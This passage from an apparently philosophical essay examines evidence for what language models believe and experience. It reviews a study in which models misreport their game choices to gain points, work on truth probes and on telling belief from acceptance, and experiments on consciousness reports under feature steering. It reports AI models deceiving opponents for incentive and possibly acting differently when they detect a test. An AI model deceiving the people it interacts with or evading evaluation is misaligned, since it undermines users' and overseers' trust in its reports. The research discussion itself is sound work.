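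Taylor and Bergen counted how often a model made one choice and then announced the other. Every model did this in at least some conditions, and three comparisons suggest that for many of them it wasn't just carelessness. Eleven of the 18 misreported their choices significantly more in Matching Pennies than in a game where nobody could win any points. Eleven misreported more when the message came before the opponent's choice, and so could influence that choice, than when the message came afterwards. The reminder "Remember that lying is morally wrong" reduced misreporting in eight models. It stopped GPT-4 from misreporting completely, but Llama 3 70B still misreported its choices at a fairly high rate.

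The effect of the points survived a stricter statistical correction in only four models. Taylor and Bergen also compared Matching Pennies with a cooperative game, Stag Hunt. In their results, they list four models that misreported less in Stag Hunt, but in their discussion they mention only one. Models that did better on separate reasoning tests tended to respond more to the incentives, but this correlation may reflect other differences in how developers trained the models.

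In Matching Pennies, the highest rate of misreporting was about 50 per cent. A player who always misreported would reveal his choice to anyone who noticed, just like the estate agent who always says the opposite of the truth. If he misreports half the time, his message gives no information about his choice, which is the best he can do against an opponent who reasons equally well.

The experiment avoids some of the difficulties that Smith and colleagues describe. The rules supply a goal, and the model chooses before it sends its message, so the message can be compared with an action, though a small one. The choice is also part of the text that the model is continuing, so the model has the information it needs to report that choice correctly. But bluffing is a normal part of such games, and a model trained on text about them may be playing the part of a good player. Taylor and Bergen define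 deception by its effects and don't claim that the models intended anything. Their results are good evidence that incentives can produce misleading messages without any instruction to mislead, but they don't show which of the four explanations is right.

### Looking inside and watching from outside

Unlike someone interpreting a person, an interpreter of a language model can examine every weight and activation in the model, and can run the same conversation thousands of times, changing one detail each time. Researchers disagree about which method will be more useful for learning what a model believes.

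Evidence from inside a model is attractive because it seems to avoid the problem of sincerity. Davidson's interpreter needed to know which sentences a speaker held true but could observe only which ones he uttered. A probe that directly detected which sentences he held true would give her that information even if he lied. To build such a probe, researchers give a model statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", label them true or false, and train the probe to predict the labels from the model's internal activity.

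Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe how probes for truth can go wrong. One early probe worked on positive statements but failed when other researchers added the word "not", so it hadn't found a general representation of truth. A probe may also detect something that usually accompanies truth. Experts accept most of the true statements in a training set, so a probe that detected expert opinion would pass the same tests as one that detected truth. But it would fail wherever the model disagreed with the experts, which may be where an interpreter most wants to know what the model thinks.

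Friedman and Duede worry mainly that a probe can't distinguish believing something from merely accepting it, a distinction they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A barrister may accept during a trial that her client is innocent, and plan everything she says around it, without believing it. We can tell by watching her outside court, where she would also act on the belief if she held it, perhaps by letting him look after her children. Belief stays much the same from one situation to another and responds to evidence, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede conclude that internal evidence is useful only alongside careful study of what a model does in many contexts.

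They compare this with research on electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electrical fields. Biologists had mapped how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They did not realise until they watched the fish catch prey that these broad signals came mostly from other fish and that prey produced narrow ones. They then tried narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

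Friedman and Duede illustrate the method's use on language models with work by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their opinions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the subject or read about it, their stated opinions had shifted significantly, and their choices had shifted too. Friedman and Duede think this is worth knowing whether or not the models have beliefs, because users can learn from it that a model may behave differently late in a long conversation.

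Their argument fits well with Lewis's view that a state counts as a belief because of what it normally does. On that view, someone who found a distinctive pattern inside a model would have no grounds for calling it a belief until she knew how it affected the model's behaviour. Training a probe shows the same dependence, because someone has to label the examples, and in a study of lying that means deciding beforehand what the model believes. An interpreter with internal evidence is therefore still caught in Davidson's circle.

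Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural evidence has its own weakness. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently during the test, as Karl did when he ran with his neighbours and doubled back behind the rocks. Internal evidence could help if the pattern inside the model stayed the same while its behaviour changed, but there may be no such pattern. Smith and colleagues mention a chess program that often plays a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line for another. The program arrives at the move through a fresh search each time, so an opponent can learn to expect it even if nothing in the program represents it. Deception might also be a regularity in a model's behaviour that has no single internal cause.

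The two kinds of evidence are most convincing when researchers use one to predict the other. Suppose a probe suggests that the estate agency's chatbot believes the house is damp. If the chatbot also works out the cost of damp treatment correctly when the agency asks for a budget, that gives the probe's reading some support, because the chatbot couldn't do the task well without the information. If it then calls the house dry only to buyers who have no survey, lying becomes a better explanation than habit or a changed belief.

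### Reports of experience

There is no equivalent of the repair budget when a chatbot says that it is conscious. We can compare a model's claim about its maths ability with its performance, but it is unclear what a model would do differently if it had experiences. With animals, researchers rely on behaviour such as tending a wound or giving up food to avoid a shock. This behaviour is good evidence because animals haven't learned from books what pain looks like.

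A language model is trained to continue human writing convincingly, including descriptions of pain, joy and fear. It can therefore produce the behaviour that people treat as a sign of feeling whether or not it feels anything. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. Because the behaviour is about as likely either way, it is weak evidence of feeling, even if the model isn't trying to fool anyone. More elaborate tests can have the same fault. Keeling and colleagues found that several models would give up success at a task to avoid a "pain" described in the instructions, and that they responded more to greater pain. In an animal this would suggest feeling, but a model could have learned it from human writing, which often describes people making the same trade.

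Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, investigated whether models' claims of subjective experience are a performance. They told seven models to "focus on any focus itself", then asked them what direct subjective experience they had, if any. In 50 trials per model, six models reported an experience at least 96 per cent of the time, and the seventh did so 66 per cent of the time. When the models had instead written about Roman history, produced ideas about consciousness, or received no preparation, six of the seven almost never reported one. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, reported experience every time with no preparation and 82 per cent of the time after writing about Rome.

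The second experiment used Llama 3.3 70B and a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many distinct patterns, called features, each labelled with what it seems to respond to. Berg and colleagues chose features whose labels related to deception and role-play, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", and suppressed or amplified them while the model answered. They again told it to focus on its own focus, then asked whether it was conscious. The answer was yes in 96 per cent of 50 trials with several of these features suppressed, and in 16 per cent with them amplified.

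Suppressing the role-play features did not reduce the model's claims of experience, as it should have if those claims were role-play. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it *denies* having experiences. They also suppressed and amplified the same features while testing the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, which suggests that the features are related to honesty in general. Suppressing them had little effect on how readily the model produced violent or sexual material, so it does not seem to have simply removed the model's trained inhibitions.

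The result is surprising and worth following up, but there are several objections to taking the claims as honest reports. Berg and colleagues themselves point out that a model might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, in which case suppressing role-play wouldn't stop it. The instruction to focus on one's own focus is also much like a meditation instruction, and people write about meditation in the same language of presence and awareness that the models produced. Different companies' models have probably learned from much of the same public writing, which could explain why they described the state in similar words. Berg and colleagues argue that this similarity is hard to explain as role-play, but it was only slightly greater than after the task about Rome (0.657 against 0.628 on their measure).

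The feature labels may also be misleading. One label describes instructions to keep up a role by hiding that the speaker is artificial. If the label is right, amplifying that feature should make a model more inclined to claim a human-like inner life, but it made such claims rarer. Perhaps the model's denials are a performance, or the feature does something other than what its label describes. The TruthfulQA result doesn't show which is true, because it compares suppression with amplification. The gap would be the same if suppression did nothing and amplification made the model's answers worse.

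If suppressing the features did make the model say what it believed, the presumption of sincerity would hold, but the report could still be mistaken. Davidson's argument gives the interpreter no reason to think the belief was true, because it concerns beliefs about surroundings that speaker and interpreter share. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, the model in this experiment, was unreliable at introspection.

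A chatbot's denials of consciousness are no better as evidence. Berg and colleagues note that developers explicitly train leading models to deny being conscious, so a chatbot may give that answer whatever the truth is. They suggest studying models that haven't had this training. In 2023, Perez and colleagues reported that a large model without any such further training agreed with "I have phenomenal consciousness" with 90 to 95 per cent consistency. But a model at that stage imitates human writers, and nearly all of them would agree with the sentence too.
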